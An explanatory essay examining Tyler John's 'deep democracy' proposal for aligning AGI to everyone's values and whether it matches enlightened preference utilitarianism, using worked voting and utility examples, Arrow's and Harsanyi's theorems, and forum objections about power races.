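# Deep democracy and enlightened preference utilitarianism as guides to the long-term future

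## Two questions and one worked choice

Deep democracy is a proposal about which values should shape the long-term future, assuming that artificial intelligence will run much of it. In an August 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, the philosopher Tyler John proposed aligning AI to a process "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". A value function scores every possible outcome, so that someone can pursue the best one. John's process would respond to everything a person values and how strongly they value it, whereas an ordinary ballot records which candidate they prefer.

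Enlightened preference utilitarianism is a value function that ranks outcomes by the total satisfaction of people's enlightened preferences, counting each person equally. An enlightened preference is what a person would want if fully informed and reasoning well. John wrote in a parenthesis that the democratic ideal he had in mind is "basically equivalent to enlightened preference utilitarianism". If he is right, following the ideal democratic process and maximizing this value function would lead to the same future.

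Philosophers have long argued about what a good future would contain. For most of that time little depended on the answer, because nobody could give a complete set of values to anything powerful enough to carry them out. AI may change that. A capable system may pursue whatever goals its developers give it, including goals they would later regret. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, mention the possibility that an artificial general intelligence becomes so powerful that its initial values stay in place for a very long time. Developers already make small choices about a system's values. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes training AI on human feedback as a pipeline that turns many people's judgements into one objective and then into the system's behaviour.

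### Who decides, and where the process ends up

One question is who should choose the values. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the technical problem of getting an AI to follow norms from the normative problem of which norms it should follow. They call an answer to the normative problem epistocratic if it comes from moral theory or experts, and democratic if it comes from the people the AI will affect. By this definition, a programmer who installs enlightened preference utilitarianism is acting epistocratically, even if the formula treats everyone equally.

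Some defenders of the democratic route expect better results from it, since people may know their own good better than experts do, and experts have biases. Others object to the epistocratic route whatever its results, because a few people would be imposing their values on the rest. Steingrüber and Baum connect this second objection with uncertainty. If someone could show that certain norms were correct, that would justify imposing them. Nobody can show this, so democrats replace the theoretical justification with a political one, that everyone had a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that either route is enough alone, and they lean towards hybrids of expert judgement and public participation.

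Giving everyone a fair say does not guarantee good values. *Position* (2026), a paper that questions aligning AI to aggregated preferences, points to majorities that endorsed discriminatory norms and distinguishes the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces.

The other question is whether a sufficiently sensitive democratic process would lead to the same outcome as enlightened preference utilitarianism. Answering it wouldn't settle who should decide, since a dictator could impose the utilitarian formula and an electorate could reject it. But the answer matters a good deal to John's proposal. A utilitarian can support deep democracy without losing anything if the outcomes are the same, but has to choose between the process and the result if they differ.

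### The worked choice

Whether they coincide depends on which preferences go into the process and on the aggregation rule, the method that turns many people's preferences into one decision. An example adapted from a question that a reader put to John illustrates this. Of 100 people, 49 want wild nature spread to other planets, one wants there to be no wild-animal suffering, and 50 don't mind either way. The group can spread nature as it is (A), spread it with the suffering engineered out (B), or spread none (C), and each person scores each option from 0 to 10.

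| | People | A: nature as it is | B: nature without suffering | C: no nature spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want nature spread | 49 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Wants no wild-animal suffering | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Indifferent | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total, leaving out the constant 250** | | 490 | 401 | 10 |
| **Total if the 49 score B at 9.9** | | 490 | 494.1 | 10 |

Under majority vote, with indifferent people abstaining, A beats B by 49 to 1 and beats C by the same margin. If the 50 indifferent people had to vote, B would beat A only if all of them chose B.

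The simple sum adds up everyone's scores. Writing $u_i(x)$ for person $i$'s score for option $x$, the total is

$$W(x) = u_1(x) + u_2(x) + \dots + u_{100}(x).$$

The 50 indifferent people add 250 to each option's total, so they don't affect the ranking. Without them, A has 490, B has 49 × 8 + 9 = 401, and C has 10, so A has the highest sum and also wins the vote.

Now suppose that the 49 like the engineered version almost as much as the original and give it 9.9. B's total rises to 494.1 and overtakes A's. The vote does not change, because all 49 still slightly prefer A. The totals are equal when the 49 give B about 9.82. Each of them then loses about 0.18 points in the move from A to B, and those losses together equal the one person's gain of 9.

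### What the scores have to mean

A person has a preference when they would rather have one option than another. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual inputs into collective decisions, usually starts with each person's preference ordering, a complete ranking of the options without cycles. This ranking gives only ordinal information. Cardinal utility also measures how strongly a person prefers one option to another, so the gaps between options can be compared. In the first version of the table, for example, utility for the 49 drops four times as much from B to C as from A to B.

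Both versions of the table contain the same orderings, so any rule that uses only orderings must give the same answer in both, and therefore cannot match the sum in both. This includes rules more refined than majority vote. The Borda count, for example, here gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Again leaving out those who are indifferent, A gets 148, B 100 and C 52 in each version.

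Cardinal numbers also create a problem, because one person's utilities have no natural unit. If we multiply the lone dissenter's scores by 11, they still describe the same preferences with the same relative strengths. But B's total in the first version becomes 392 + 99 = 491, one more than A's. If we multiply the original scores by 393 instead, C wins with 3,930 to B's 3,929.

To rule this out, someone has to make an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. The sum requires comparable gains but not comparable starting levels, because adding a constant to one person's scores raises every total by the same amount.

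The worked choice compares people's preferences by setting the distance between the worst and best options at 10 for everyone who has a preference. That is a substantive assumption about fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a modest person who is content with cheap food and another whom only caviar satisfies. If both score 10 when they get what they want, are they equally well off? A simpler problem is that some people grade more harshly than others.

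The economist Kenneth Arrow thought interpersonal comparisons of utility meaningless, and his theorem of 1951 shows how little is possible without them. With three or more options, no rule can turn orderings into a social ordering while meeting five conditions together: it must accept every combination of individual orderings, always produce a complete ranking without cycles, follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and have no dictator. Amartya Sen later proved that cardinal utilities do not remove the problem if they remain incomparable between people. Once gains are comparable, the utilitarian sum meets all five conditions. (The economist John Harsanyi argued for the sum with a theorem of his own.)

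Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, examines the claim that every social choice needs interpersonal comparisons, agreeing with current theorists that it is false on a narrow reading but defending a revised version on a broader one. Enlightened preference utilitarianism does need them, because its total has no meaning unless a point for one person is worth the same as a point for another.

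### Actual and enlightened preferences

So far, the scores are the ones people happen to give. *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on language models and justice, treats preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave, but not as the final standard, because people can express preferences that are prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating. In an old example from social choice theory, two men want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their preference is unanimous, but it rests on beliefs that cannot both be true.

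Idealisation is the procedure that turns a person's actual preferences into enlightened ones. The two versions of the worked choice can represent preferences before and after idealisation. Suppose the 49 gave B only 8 because they had never thought about how wild animals live, and that full information would lead them to give it 9.9. Summing everyone's preferences then favours A before idealisation and B after it, whereas a majority vote favours A both times. Majority rule can therefore depart from utilitarianism even when voters are well informed.

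Information won't necessarily have this effect. The 49 might equally learn something about engineered ecosystems that puts them off, and mark B down to 6.

### Democracy as procedure and as responsiveness

"Democracy" can mean a way of making decisions or a relation between what people want and what they get. The first sense covers voting, choosing officials by lot and public deliberation. Schmidt and Barrett list freedom, equality, fairness and collective self-rule as the values that people find in such procedures apart from their results.

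Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and ensures that an option that is tied or ahead wins if it gains support.

The political scientist Robert Dahl expressed the second sense when he called "continued responsiveness of the government to the preferences of its citizens" a key characteristic of democracy. Ingham (2013), who quotes him, notes that this can naturally be read as a demand to respect the wishes of majorities, and that the demand seems incoherent in some situations, because majorities can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

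John's definition is an extreme version of the second sense, responsiveness. A machine that knew everyone's preferences and maximised their sum would be extremely responsive, but nobody would have voted, set an agenda or been able to remove it. The equivalence he claims is much more plausible for responsiveness than for procedure.

A vote can come closer to the sum if ballots are weighted. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that, between two options, total utility is greatest when each person's vote counts in proportion to their stake, which is the difference in utility for them between the two outcomes. In the first version of the worked choice, each of the 49 has a stake of 2 in A over B, so A wins 98 to 9. In the second, their stakes are 0.1 each, so B wins 9 to 4.9, in agreement with the sum.

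Unequal weights violate one of May's conditions because they don't treat all voters alike. A defender could answer that the rule gives equal weight to equal stakes. That is a different idea of political equality from one person, one vote, and it requires somebody to know the stakes.

### Wants and judgements

People can use a score to express what they want or what they believe is right. A total of what people want is complete once everyone is counted, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is mistaken. People combine judgements about what is right to get closer to the truth, so the majority can be wrong.

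The classic argument for pooling judgments is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. Suppose each voter independently has a 60% chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly. A majority of three voters is then right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter's chance is 40% instead, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

Steingrüber and Baum are cautious about using the theorem for the values of an AI. Voters almost never meet its original conditions of competence and independence, though weaker versions exist. Experts could also vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. And the theorem assumes that voters have a correct answer to find, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about moral truth that made the democratic route attractive. Schmidt and Barrett also worry that perhaps nobody is very competent on questions about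 the far future. They add that this might favour a diverse crowd over a panel of experts who know little more than anyone else.

Theorists disagree about whether an actual vote expresses a preference or a view about the common interest. In *Voting and Democracy*, Christiano describes the idea that votes express preferences as one of two widely held answers. David Estlund argued in *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* that no understanding of "preference" is adequate, and that democratic theory should interpret votes as statements about the common interest.

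Majority voting can go wrong when some people vote for their own interests and others vote for the common good. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells an example by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. In it, 40% of voters would benefit from one policy and vote for it out of self-interest. The other 60% would benefit from a rival policy, but they vote for whichever policy they think serves the common good, and a fifth of them mistakenly choose the first. The first policy wins with 52% of the vote, although it benefits a minority and only 20% of the population believe it serves the common good.

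The worked choice may also mix tastes with moral beliefs. The reader who put the original question to John thought the one person in a hundred had the correct values. If that person is reporting a moral belief and the 49 simply like forests, then the totals of 490, 401 and 10 count tastes and a moral belief together.

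## Tyler John's proposal of deep democracy

John wrote his post for people who aren't going to give their own moral views to the most powerful AI systems, and he suggests three reasons they might have. Most can't, because more powerful people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without consulting them. Some object on principle, since imposing their values on everyone else would be "uncooperative, undemocratic, coercive". Others see that if many people tried it, each would rush to build a system with their own values first, and the race would destroy much of what they were fighting over.

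These reasons don't apply equally to everyone. Lack of power rules out grabbing control for nearly all of us, but not for the few who have the power, and they may or may not be moved by the objection of principle. The race gives even a selfish contestant a reason to want a rule against grabbing control, but only if the rule also binds the other contestants.

John calls deep democracy a good "next-best option". An AI with your values would do better by your own standards, but he claims that if you rule out such an AI, the best remaining aim is a process sensitive to everyone's values.

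John has little attachment to elections as the way to achieve deep democracy. The process could be voting, bargaining between AI systems that represent people with different interests, or very good markets in which people start with roughly equal wealth and power. He even allows a lottery that makes a random person dictator, and calls it deep democracy "ex ante", meaning before the draw, when everyone has the same chance. He doubts that deep democracy requires writing a democratic procedure into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, or nationalising the companies that build the models.

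John admits that deep democracy is mostly impractical today. People elect representatives partly because nobody can compute what would best satisfy a whole society. He expects AI to make deeper versions feasible by helping people explore their own values and find compromises. He also thinks AGI may weaken the interests that would block such a system now. But it might strengthen them instead, and the post gives no reason to think that less likely.

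### The claimed benefits

The first benefits John lists are avoiding an arbitrary dictator and avoiding a tyranny of the majority, in which 51% of people get whatever they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, treats both as obstacles to a very good future. If only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them will support the correct moral view. If majorities decide everything, they can ban things that matter little to them but a lot to a minority. John's lottery would avoid the tyranny of the majority only by installing an arbitrary dictator, so not all of his examples have every benefit he lists.

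He also promises that whatever you care about will have some part in the long-term future, "no matter what it is", and that the outcome will reflect both how many people care about something and how much they care.

Another benefit is what John calls moral hedging. If everyone has a say, every moral theory that people hold has some influence, and a mistaken theory can't take over and destroy everything of value. This is a real protection, but a theory's influence depends on the number and strength of its supporters, not on how likely it is to be true, so a true theory with no supporters would have no influence.

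The most distinctive benefit concerns values that differ enormously in scale. If value follows a power law, a few possible futures are worth vastly more than the rest. John argued in *Power Laws of Value*, a March 2025 post, that this will become more likely as technology gives us more options. Today the things we value most are animals, including ourselves, and biology limits what they can be like. Future people could make almost anything. They would have to decide, for instance, whether to keep a habitable solar system for living things or surround its star with machines that collect energy for computers.

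In the comments on his deep democracy post, John gave the example of someone who values hedonium, a hypothetical arrangement of matter that produces as much pleasure as possible. Suppose this person thinks hedonium is 10<sup>20</sup> times as valuable as whatever people would otherwise make. They would lose almost everything they hoped for in a future without hedonium, which a majority vote might produce. If they instead control a thousandth of the resources, they can secure about a thousandth of the value of the best possible future by their standards, which is still 10<sup>17</sup> times as good as a future without hedonium.

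### A share for everyone or the highest total

Guaranteeing every value a place doesn't fit with John's claim that his democratic ideal is "basically equivalent to enlightened preference utilitarianism". Suppose the scores in the first version of the worked choice are already enlightened preferences. The utilitarian then picks A, nature as it is, which the lone dissenter scores at 0. Even if the dissenter raised their score for B, nature without suffering, from 9 to 10, B's total would rise only from 401 to 402, still below A's 490.

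The dissenter's scores can still change the result. When the 49 people who want nature give B 9.9, B wins only because of the dissenter's 9 points. In that sense, the sum is sensitive to the dissenter's values, as John's definition requires. But being able to change the result in some cases is much weaker than always having a place in the future.

Perhaps the example is unfair because everyone must accept the same policy on every planet. So let the group use B on a fraction $f$ of the planets and A on the others, with each person's score changing in proportion. The total is then

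$$W(f) = 490(1-f) + 401f = 490 - 89f.$$

This is highest when $f$ is zero. When a planet moves from A to B, the 49 always lose more than the dissenter gains, so maximizing the sum leaves the dissenter with no planets.

The result changes if the dissenter's first few planets matter most. Suppose a fraction $f$ gives the dissenter a gain of $9\sqrt{f}$ instead of $9f$. The total becomes $490 - 98f + 9\sqrt{f}$, which is highest at about $f = 0.0021$, or one planet in 474. A utilitarian sum can therefore give minorities a share when each additional planet benefits them less. But the gains don't diminish for the hedonium enthusiast, whose values John's power-law argument was meant to protect.

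For such values, maximizing the sum tends to give one side everything. Suppose 1,000 people divide the universe's resources, and one wants hedonium while the other 999 agree on something else. Each person's score is proportional to the resources devoted to what they want. If everyone uses the same scale, the 999 get everything. If the person who wants hedonium enters 10<sup>20</sup> where the others enter 1, hedonium gets everything. John had in mind that hedonium would get a thousandth of the resources, which neither calculation produces.

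In his replies to comments, John also describes a compromise rather than a sum. The reader whose question inspired the worked choice had asked how deep democracy would stop the 49% who want nature from trampling the 1%. John suggested picturing preference utilitarianism to see how it might work. He then said that, where values directly oppose each other, the group might spread nature "48% hard instead of 49% hard", though he didn't mean the numbers literally. But if each person's score rises or falls steadily with the amount of nature spread, maximizing the sum would mean spreading as much as possible, because 49 people are for it and only one is against.

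John also hoped that people would find options both sides liked, such as spreading nature without sentience. That is option B, which has the highest sum only if the 49 like it nearly as much as A. When another reader pointed out that the bargaining rule he prefers seldom gives the highest total, John agreed that the two could differ drastically and said he wasn't trying to approximate classical utilitarianism directly.

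It's also unclear whether John's process starts from enlightened preferences or from the ones people have now. In his definition, he mentions a person's entire value function but doesn't specify how much reflection has gone into it. MinusGix, a commenter on the forum, thought the proposal was effectively equivalent to coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea in which an AI acts on what people would want after further thought. The commenter saw the difference as whether the process uses extrapolated values by default.

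So "basically equivalent" is too strong, because John wants every value to have some place in the outcome, and maximizing a sum can leave a value out entirely.

### Gambling on total control

A reader asked John why someone confident in a demanding moral view should compromise rather than try to optimise the whole future for that view and accept a small chance of getting nearly everything. John replied that this was close to the thinking that had turned him from a "utilitarian supervillain" into a supporter of deep democracy.

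If someone's values are linear in resources, twice the resources are worth twice as much to them. If total control is worth 1, a guaranteed share $s$ is worth $s$, and a chance $p$ of total control, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $p$. A guaranteed 1% of the resources therefore has the same expected value as a 1% chance of all of them.

Power laws don't break the tie, because if hedonium is 10<sup>20</sup> times as valuable as anything else, the value of both options is multiplied equally. John's comparison between a thousandth of the resources and none shows why a hedonium enthusiast should prefer deep democracy to a majority vote that ignores them, but it doesn't show that they should prefer it to trying to seize control. That depends on other factors, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

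| Assumption | An attempt at total control | A certain 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of winning, and the loser gets nothing | 1% | 1% |
| The same, but the contest destroys a fifth of the resources | 0.8% | 1% |
| 1% chance of winning, and the loser still gets a 1% share | 1.99% | 1% |
| 1% chance of winning, with value equal to the square root of the share | 1% | 10% |
| 5% chance of winning, and the contest destroys a fifth | 4% | 1% |

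The losses from racing favour agreement, as John says, and he adds that others might punish a would-be dictator by cutting them out of the settlement. This threat matters more than it may seem, because someone who could fail and still take their ordinary share would nearly double their expected value by trying. Even if the contest destroyed a fifth of everything, trying would raise their expected value unless losers faced about a 75% chance of exclusion.

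Diminishing returns make the certain share far more attractive. In the fourth row, the gambler would need a 10% chance of winning to match it. Forethought's essay suggests that many self-interested wants have diminishing returns, because beyond some point consuming more adds little. Returns on altruistic wants tend to diminish more slowly, perhaps not at all. But selfish people can also have linear wants, such as an ever-growing number of blissful copies of themselves, or galaxies to own as collector's items. The people most willing to gamble might therefore include both devoted altruists and selfish people with linear wants.

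The last row is the hardest for John's proposal, because powerful people may do better in a contest than under a system that gives weight to people rather than power. Suppose 1% of humanity shares the values of someone who runs a leading AI company and has a 5% chance of taking control. If that person's values are linear and they have no scruples about trying, they gain on average unless the contest destroys more than 80% of the resources. John concedes that for people with a lot of power, gambling on dictatorship "could be worth it". He thinks races and punishment still count against it, but how much they count depends on the other contestants.

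Forethought's essay considers a similar worry, that if a very good future is a narrow target and other people will never come to share your values, you should seek as much personal power as you can. The essay's answer depends on how far people's moral views would converge after reflection in good conditions. In one scenario, almost nobody with different starting preferences converges. In a second, humans converge with one another, but not with aliens or AIs. In a third, a reasonably large fraction of all these beings converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the second scenario less plausible than many people do, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead different people to exactly the same narrow target.

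Suppose nobody converges, and you have a billionth of the world's power. In the essay's example, the future is on track to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. If you spent your life multiplying your power by 100, you could raise that to a millionth. Suppose instead that many beings would converge, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving future would achieve 10% of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also add about a millionth of the best possible future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person who devotes their life to the problem can do more good than that without seeking power.

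Another reason, which they call much more debatable, is that MacAskill thinks he would care more about what happens on a cosmic scale if broad convergence turned out to be possible. For both reasons, they act mostly as if it is.

This is a good argument for most people, since almost nobody can multiply their power by much more than 100. But it doesn't help much with the people John has most cause to worry about. If nobody converges, a 1% chance of total control is worth 10,000 times as much as the one-millionth share in the essay's example, and Forethought explicitly makes an exception for anyone able to "enormously multiply" their power. Such a person might still hold back because they expect convergence or think seizing control is wrong.

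### Objections in the discussion

One commenter complained that deep democracy, as John had described it, was close to being good by definition. It would be nice to respond to every person's values, the commenter said, but any specific system will make trade-offs that people can object to. The commenter also doubted that there is any neutral way to give someone more weight because they believe the stakes are higher.

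John agreed that his short post was unspecific and that no method is fully neutral, but he thought some methods were much more neutral than others and could win much broader consent. He named two bargaining rules he liked, as well as quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last, with AI agents looking for compromises. He said he was mainly asking which values should guide the future, and was "fairly agnostic" about the mechanism.

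That reply clarifies his aim but doesn't answer the objection, because the mechanisms on his list can produce different futures. For example, if his lottery decided the worked choice, and the group redrew whenever an indifferent person won, there would be a 98% chance that nature spreads as it is and a 2% chance that it doesn't spread at all. The dissenter's expected score would be 0.2 points, compared with 0 under the utilitarian sum, but the expected total would fall from 490 to 480.4. The commenter had in mind this kind of trade-off, in which people must judge whether the dissenter's slightly better prospects justify the loss.

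The reader who had asked about wild animals also objected that someone who builds a deeply democratic AI must value deep democracy, so they are still aligning it to their own values. The reader asked why that would be better than building a utilitarian AI, which also takes everyone's preferences into account. Another commenter answered that the AI would follow what everyone values. This is true of its decisions once it is running, but the builder still chooses whose preferences count and how to combine them.

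John agreed that deep democracy isn't neutral and that it will produce worse outcomes than you would choose yourself. He defended it as a compromise that a large majority of people could each prefer to the default of conflict or an unwelcome dictator. This is a reasonable answer, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim of equivalence. If deep democracy were the same as enlightened preference utilitarianism, he could have said that the two AIs would do the same thing. Maximizing a utilitarian sum also doesn't ensure that each person gains from joining. In the worked choice, the dissenter scores the winning option at 0 and would have no reason to agree to it.

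The same reader argued that an AI aligned to their values would be nice to everyone, and probably nicer than one following the unreflective preferences of all living humans, for instance in how it treated animals and digital minds. The reader admitted that the case was hypothetical, since nobody was going to align AGI to their values in particular. Any rule that lets one person decide has to work for whoever ends up in that position, and John asks in his post what happens if you get a dictator you don't like.

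The commenter who had asked for a specific system made a more careful version of this objection. They argued that it isn't obvious that a leader with total power would do worse than a democratic process if that leader were unsure about morality, wanted to deliberate and cared about other people. According to Forethought's essay, a surprising number of people who read its drafts thought that even a global dictator, in the right conditions, would work out what is good and pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this, because people can reflect without factual or logical mistakes and still reach different views, and a dictator who learned what was best might not want to do it.

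The commenter was no keener on a democratic AI with total power, and thought it might be better for nobody to have such an AI. That objection applies only to some versions of John's proposal. John said in his replies that he sometimes takes deep democracy to mean avoiding too much centralisation and having free markets with a lot of redistribution.

It's also unclear who would adopt deep democracy. The commenter pointed out that, whatever everyone else does, an individual will usually get more of what they want from an AI that serves them. Companies sell models for many different uses, and customers want help with specific tasks. If a model kept ignoring instructions to pursue a larger moral plan, people would stop using it. Executives may therefore never decide which moral theory their models should follow.

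John replied that AI executives do discuss this, and mentioned Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He added that the question would become more pressing if one company got far ahead of the rest. As for individuals, he appealed to bargaining theory, according to which an agreement that avoids wasteful races can be in almost everyone's interest.

People can have a reason to break an agreement even when it benefits all of them. Suppose two equally strong groups can share a future worth 100 points. If both keep to a deal, each gets 50. If both race, they destroy a fifth of the value and have equal chances of winning the rest, so each expects 40. But if one races in secret while the other keeps the deal, the racer might have a 90% chance of getting everything, so it expects 90 points and the other expects 10. Whatever the other group does, each does better by racing, although both would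 prefer the deal to a race.

John says deep democracy prevents races because the outcome is the same whoever wins. That would be true if every possible winner were certain to hand over control. Until the contestants can check and enforce one another's promises, a group that expects the others to hand over power, but isn't certain they will, still has a reason to win the race.

The commenter also suggested that trade already aggregates people's preferences in detail, and John strongly agreed, provided that people start with roughly equal wealth. AI companies already talk about democratic input into how their models behave. John thought such efforts could be deep or shallow, but he shared the commenter's doubt that they would lead to anything meaningful.

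## Harsanyi's case for summing informed preferences

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument that the fair way to combine people's preferences is to add them up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism without defending the step of adding up preferences. Harsanyi derived that step from premises about rational choice and respect for individuals. He sketched one argument in 1953, which he later turned into a theorem, and proved another theorem in 1955.

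These theorems are the best support for Tyler John's claim that deep democracy and enlightened preference utilitarianism are basically equivalent. Anyone who wants a democratic process, whatever its mechanism, to depart from a sum of utilities has to reject at least one of Harsanyi's premises.

### Measuring preferences with gambles

Both theorems measure how strongly people want things by the risks they would take to get them. Suppose someone's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 10. We score an option in between by finding the gamble between best and worst that they consider equally good. In the worked choice, the 49 people who want nature spread score B, nature without suffering, at 8 if they consider getting B for certain as good as an 80% chance of A, nature as it is, and a 20% chance of no nature at all. If they score B at 9.9, they would give it up only for a gamble with more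 than a 99% chance of A.

Economists call these scores von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after the two theorists who showed in the 1940s what conditions a person's preferences must meet for the scores to exist. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and must not prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. If they prefer one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of something else into both must not reverse the preference. And no outcome can be so good or so terrible that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. Anyone who meets these conditions ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

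### The impartial observer

If a poor person recommends an income distribution that favours the poor, others can't tell whether she is being fair or self-interested. Mongin and Pivato use this example in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* to explain why Harsanyi's 1953 argument imagines an observer who doesn't know her own identity. The observer has an equal chance of being anyone in society, and she will take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances.

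Harsanyi assumed that the observer ranks gambles by expected utility, and that whatever she prefers is better for society. He also assumed that if she were certain to become Ann, she would want what Ann wants. With $n$ people, she therefore values an option $x$ at

$$W(x) = \frac{1}{n}\big(U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_n(x)\big),$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility, on a suitably chosen scale. With the scores in the first version of the worked choice, A is worth 7.4 to her, B 6.51 and C 2.6. If the 49 raise their score for B to 9.9, it is worth 7.441 and she switches to B. These are the earlier totals, including the 250 points from indifferent people, divided by 100.

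The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to reach a very different conclusion. He denied that ignorance justifies equal probabilities, and thought that people who didn't know their place in society would choose the option that is best for whoever ends up worst off. If we apply his rule directly to the scores, B wins in both versions, because nobody scores it below 5, while A and C each get a 0 from somebody. A drawback of this rule is that it ignores how unlikely the observer is to be the one dissenter among 100 people.

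It's also hard to imagine being Harsanyi's observer. Mongin and Pivato suggest that Alice, as the observer, could take on some of the traits behind Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's preferences, but presumably not all of them. If she gives up all her own tastes, it is unclear who is making the judgement. Harsanyi thought his 1955 theorem, which doesn't involve anyone changing places, needed much weaker assumptions.

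### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 theorem has three premises. The first is that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the expected-utility conditions, and the second is that society's ranking of gambles does too. The third, the ex ante Pareto principle, is that if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, it is at least as good for society, and if someone also finds it strictly better, it is better for society. The principle is called "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out.

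For Harsanyi, the Pareto principle expressed individualism. A state or a culture has no interests that count apart from those of the people in it. The reason for holding society to the expected-utility conditions is that a government also has to choose under risk, and should do so consistently. From these premises, Harsanyi concluded that the social value of an option is

$$W(x) = a_1U_1(x) + a_2U_2(x) + \dots + a_nU_n(x) + b.$$

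The weights $a_1$ to $a_n$ are positive numbers, and the constant $b$ makes no difference to the ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people, Ann and Bob, that uses little mathematics. Let each have utility 0 in their worst outcome and 1 in their best. Let $M(a,b)$ be the social value of an outcome that gives Ann utility $a$ and Bob utility $b$, with $M(0,0)=0$ and $M(1,1)=1$.

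Now compare two gambles on a fair coin. In the "together" gamble, heads gives Ann $a$ and Bob $b$, and tails gives them both 0. In the "separate" gamble, heads gives Ann $a$ and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob $b$. Ann has a 50% chance of $a$ in either gamble, and Bob has a 50% chance of $b$, so neither of them cares which one they face. By the Pareto principle, society is indifferent too. Since society ranks gambles by expected utility,

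$$\tfrac12 M(a,b) + \tfrac12 M(0,0) = \tfrac12 M(a,0) + \tfrac12 M(0,b),$$

and therefore $M(a,b) = M(a,0) + M(0,b)$.

It remains to find the two terms on the right. By the definition of her utility, Ann is indifferent between $a$ for certain and a gamble with probability $a$ of her best outcome and her worst otherwise. If Bob gets 0 either way, society must be indifferent as well, so $M(a,0) = a\,M(1,0)$. The same reasoning for Bob gives $M(0,b) = b\,M(0,1)$. If we call the constants $M(1,0)$ and $M(0,1)$ $w$ and $v$, then

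$$M(a,b) = wa + vb,$$

which is a weighted sum.

The crucial step is the coin toss. An egalitarian might prefer the "together" gamble when $a$ and $b$ are equal, because Ann and Bob end up equal whichever way the coin lands. But the egalitarian would then be overruling Ann and Bob, who are both indifferent between the gambles.

The theorem also creates a problem for John's hope that every value will have some place in the future. Suppose the group puts B on 1% of the planets and A on the rest, and everyone's score changes in proportion. Each person then finds this compromise exactly as good as a 1% chance of B everywhere and a 99% chance of A everywhere. By the Pareto principle, society must rank them equally. But under expected utility, a gamble between A and B can't be better than both A and B, so neither can the compromise. Anyone who thinks the compromise is best has to reject one of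 Harsanyi's premises, and so does anyone who wants to maximise the product of people's gains instead of the sum.

### A fair chance

The economist Peter Diamond rejected the premise that society should follow expected utility. In a version of his 1967 example, Ann and Bob each have utility 1 if they get a prize and 0 if they don't. We can give the prize to Ann or toss a coin for it. Total utility is 1 in every case, so the sum gives no reason to prefer either method. Diamond thought we should toss the coin, because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

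Harsanyi replied that society should meet ordinary standards of rationality, but, as the economist Amartya Sen noted, Diamond's example challenges those standards. Mongin and Pivato prefer another of Harsanyi's replies, which appeals to the "great lottery of life". He argued that before anyone knew who they would be, Bob had the same chance as Ann of ending up in her position, so a further draw adds nothing. This is unlikely to satisfy Bob, who can't use that chance now. The economist Simon Grant and his colleagues have argued that a chance of being someone else differs from a chance of getting something as yourself, and that an observer may treat the two differently.

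A utilitarian could also count fairness among the things people want. If Ann and Bob each value a fair draw at 0.1, whoever wins, then tossing the coin has a total of 1.2 and is better than giving Ann the prize. This fits John's proposal well, since a person's entire value function includes any views they have about procedures. But this approach protects fairness only as far as people care about it. If neither Ann nor Bob minds how we allocate the prize, the gift and the coin toss again have the same total.

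Equal chances can also produce more unequal results, and John's lottery for a dictator is an extreme case. Mongin and Pivato take another example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico. One policy gives Ann 3 and Bob 1 for certain, while under another, a coin flip decides who gets 4 and who gets 0. The coin flip gives each of them an expected 2, but the final gap between them is 4 instead of 2.

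### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorems apply to gambles with known odds, like roulette. When people have to estimate the odds themselves, they often disagree, and the aggregation theorem can fail.

Suppose the two men who want to fight a duel each value winning at 10, losing at −20, and not fighting at 0. If each thinks he has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 from the duel. Both want to fight, so the Pareto principle favours fighting. But whoever wins, the total will be 10 − 20 = −10. An observer who weighs the men equally will therefore oppose the duel, whatever she believes about their chances.

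Mongin and Pivato explain why the problem is general. If two people differ both in what they want and in their probabilities, but agree about at least one choice, no social ranking can satisfy the expected-utility conditions and also respect unanimity. Calculating an expected utility for society requires a single set of probabilities, but a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities contains two sets, and in general no single set will reproduce that sum.

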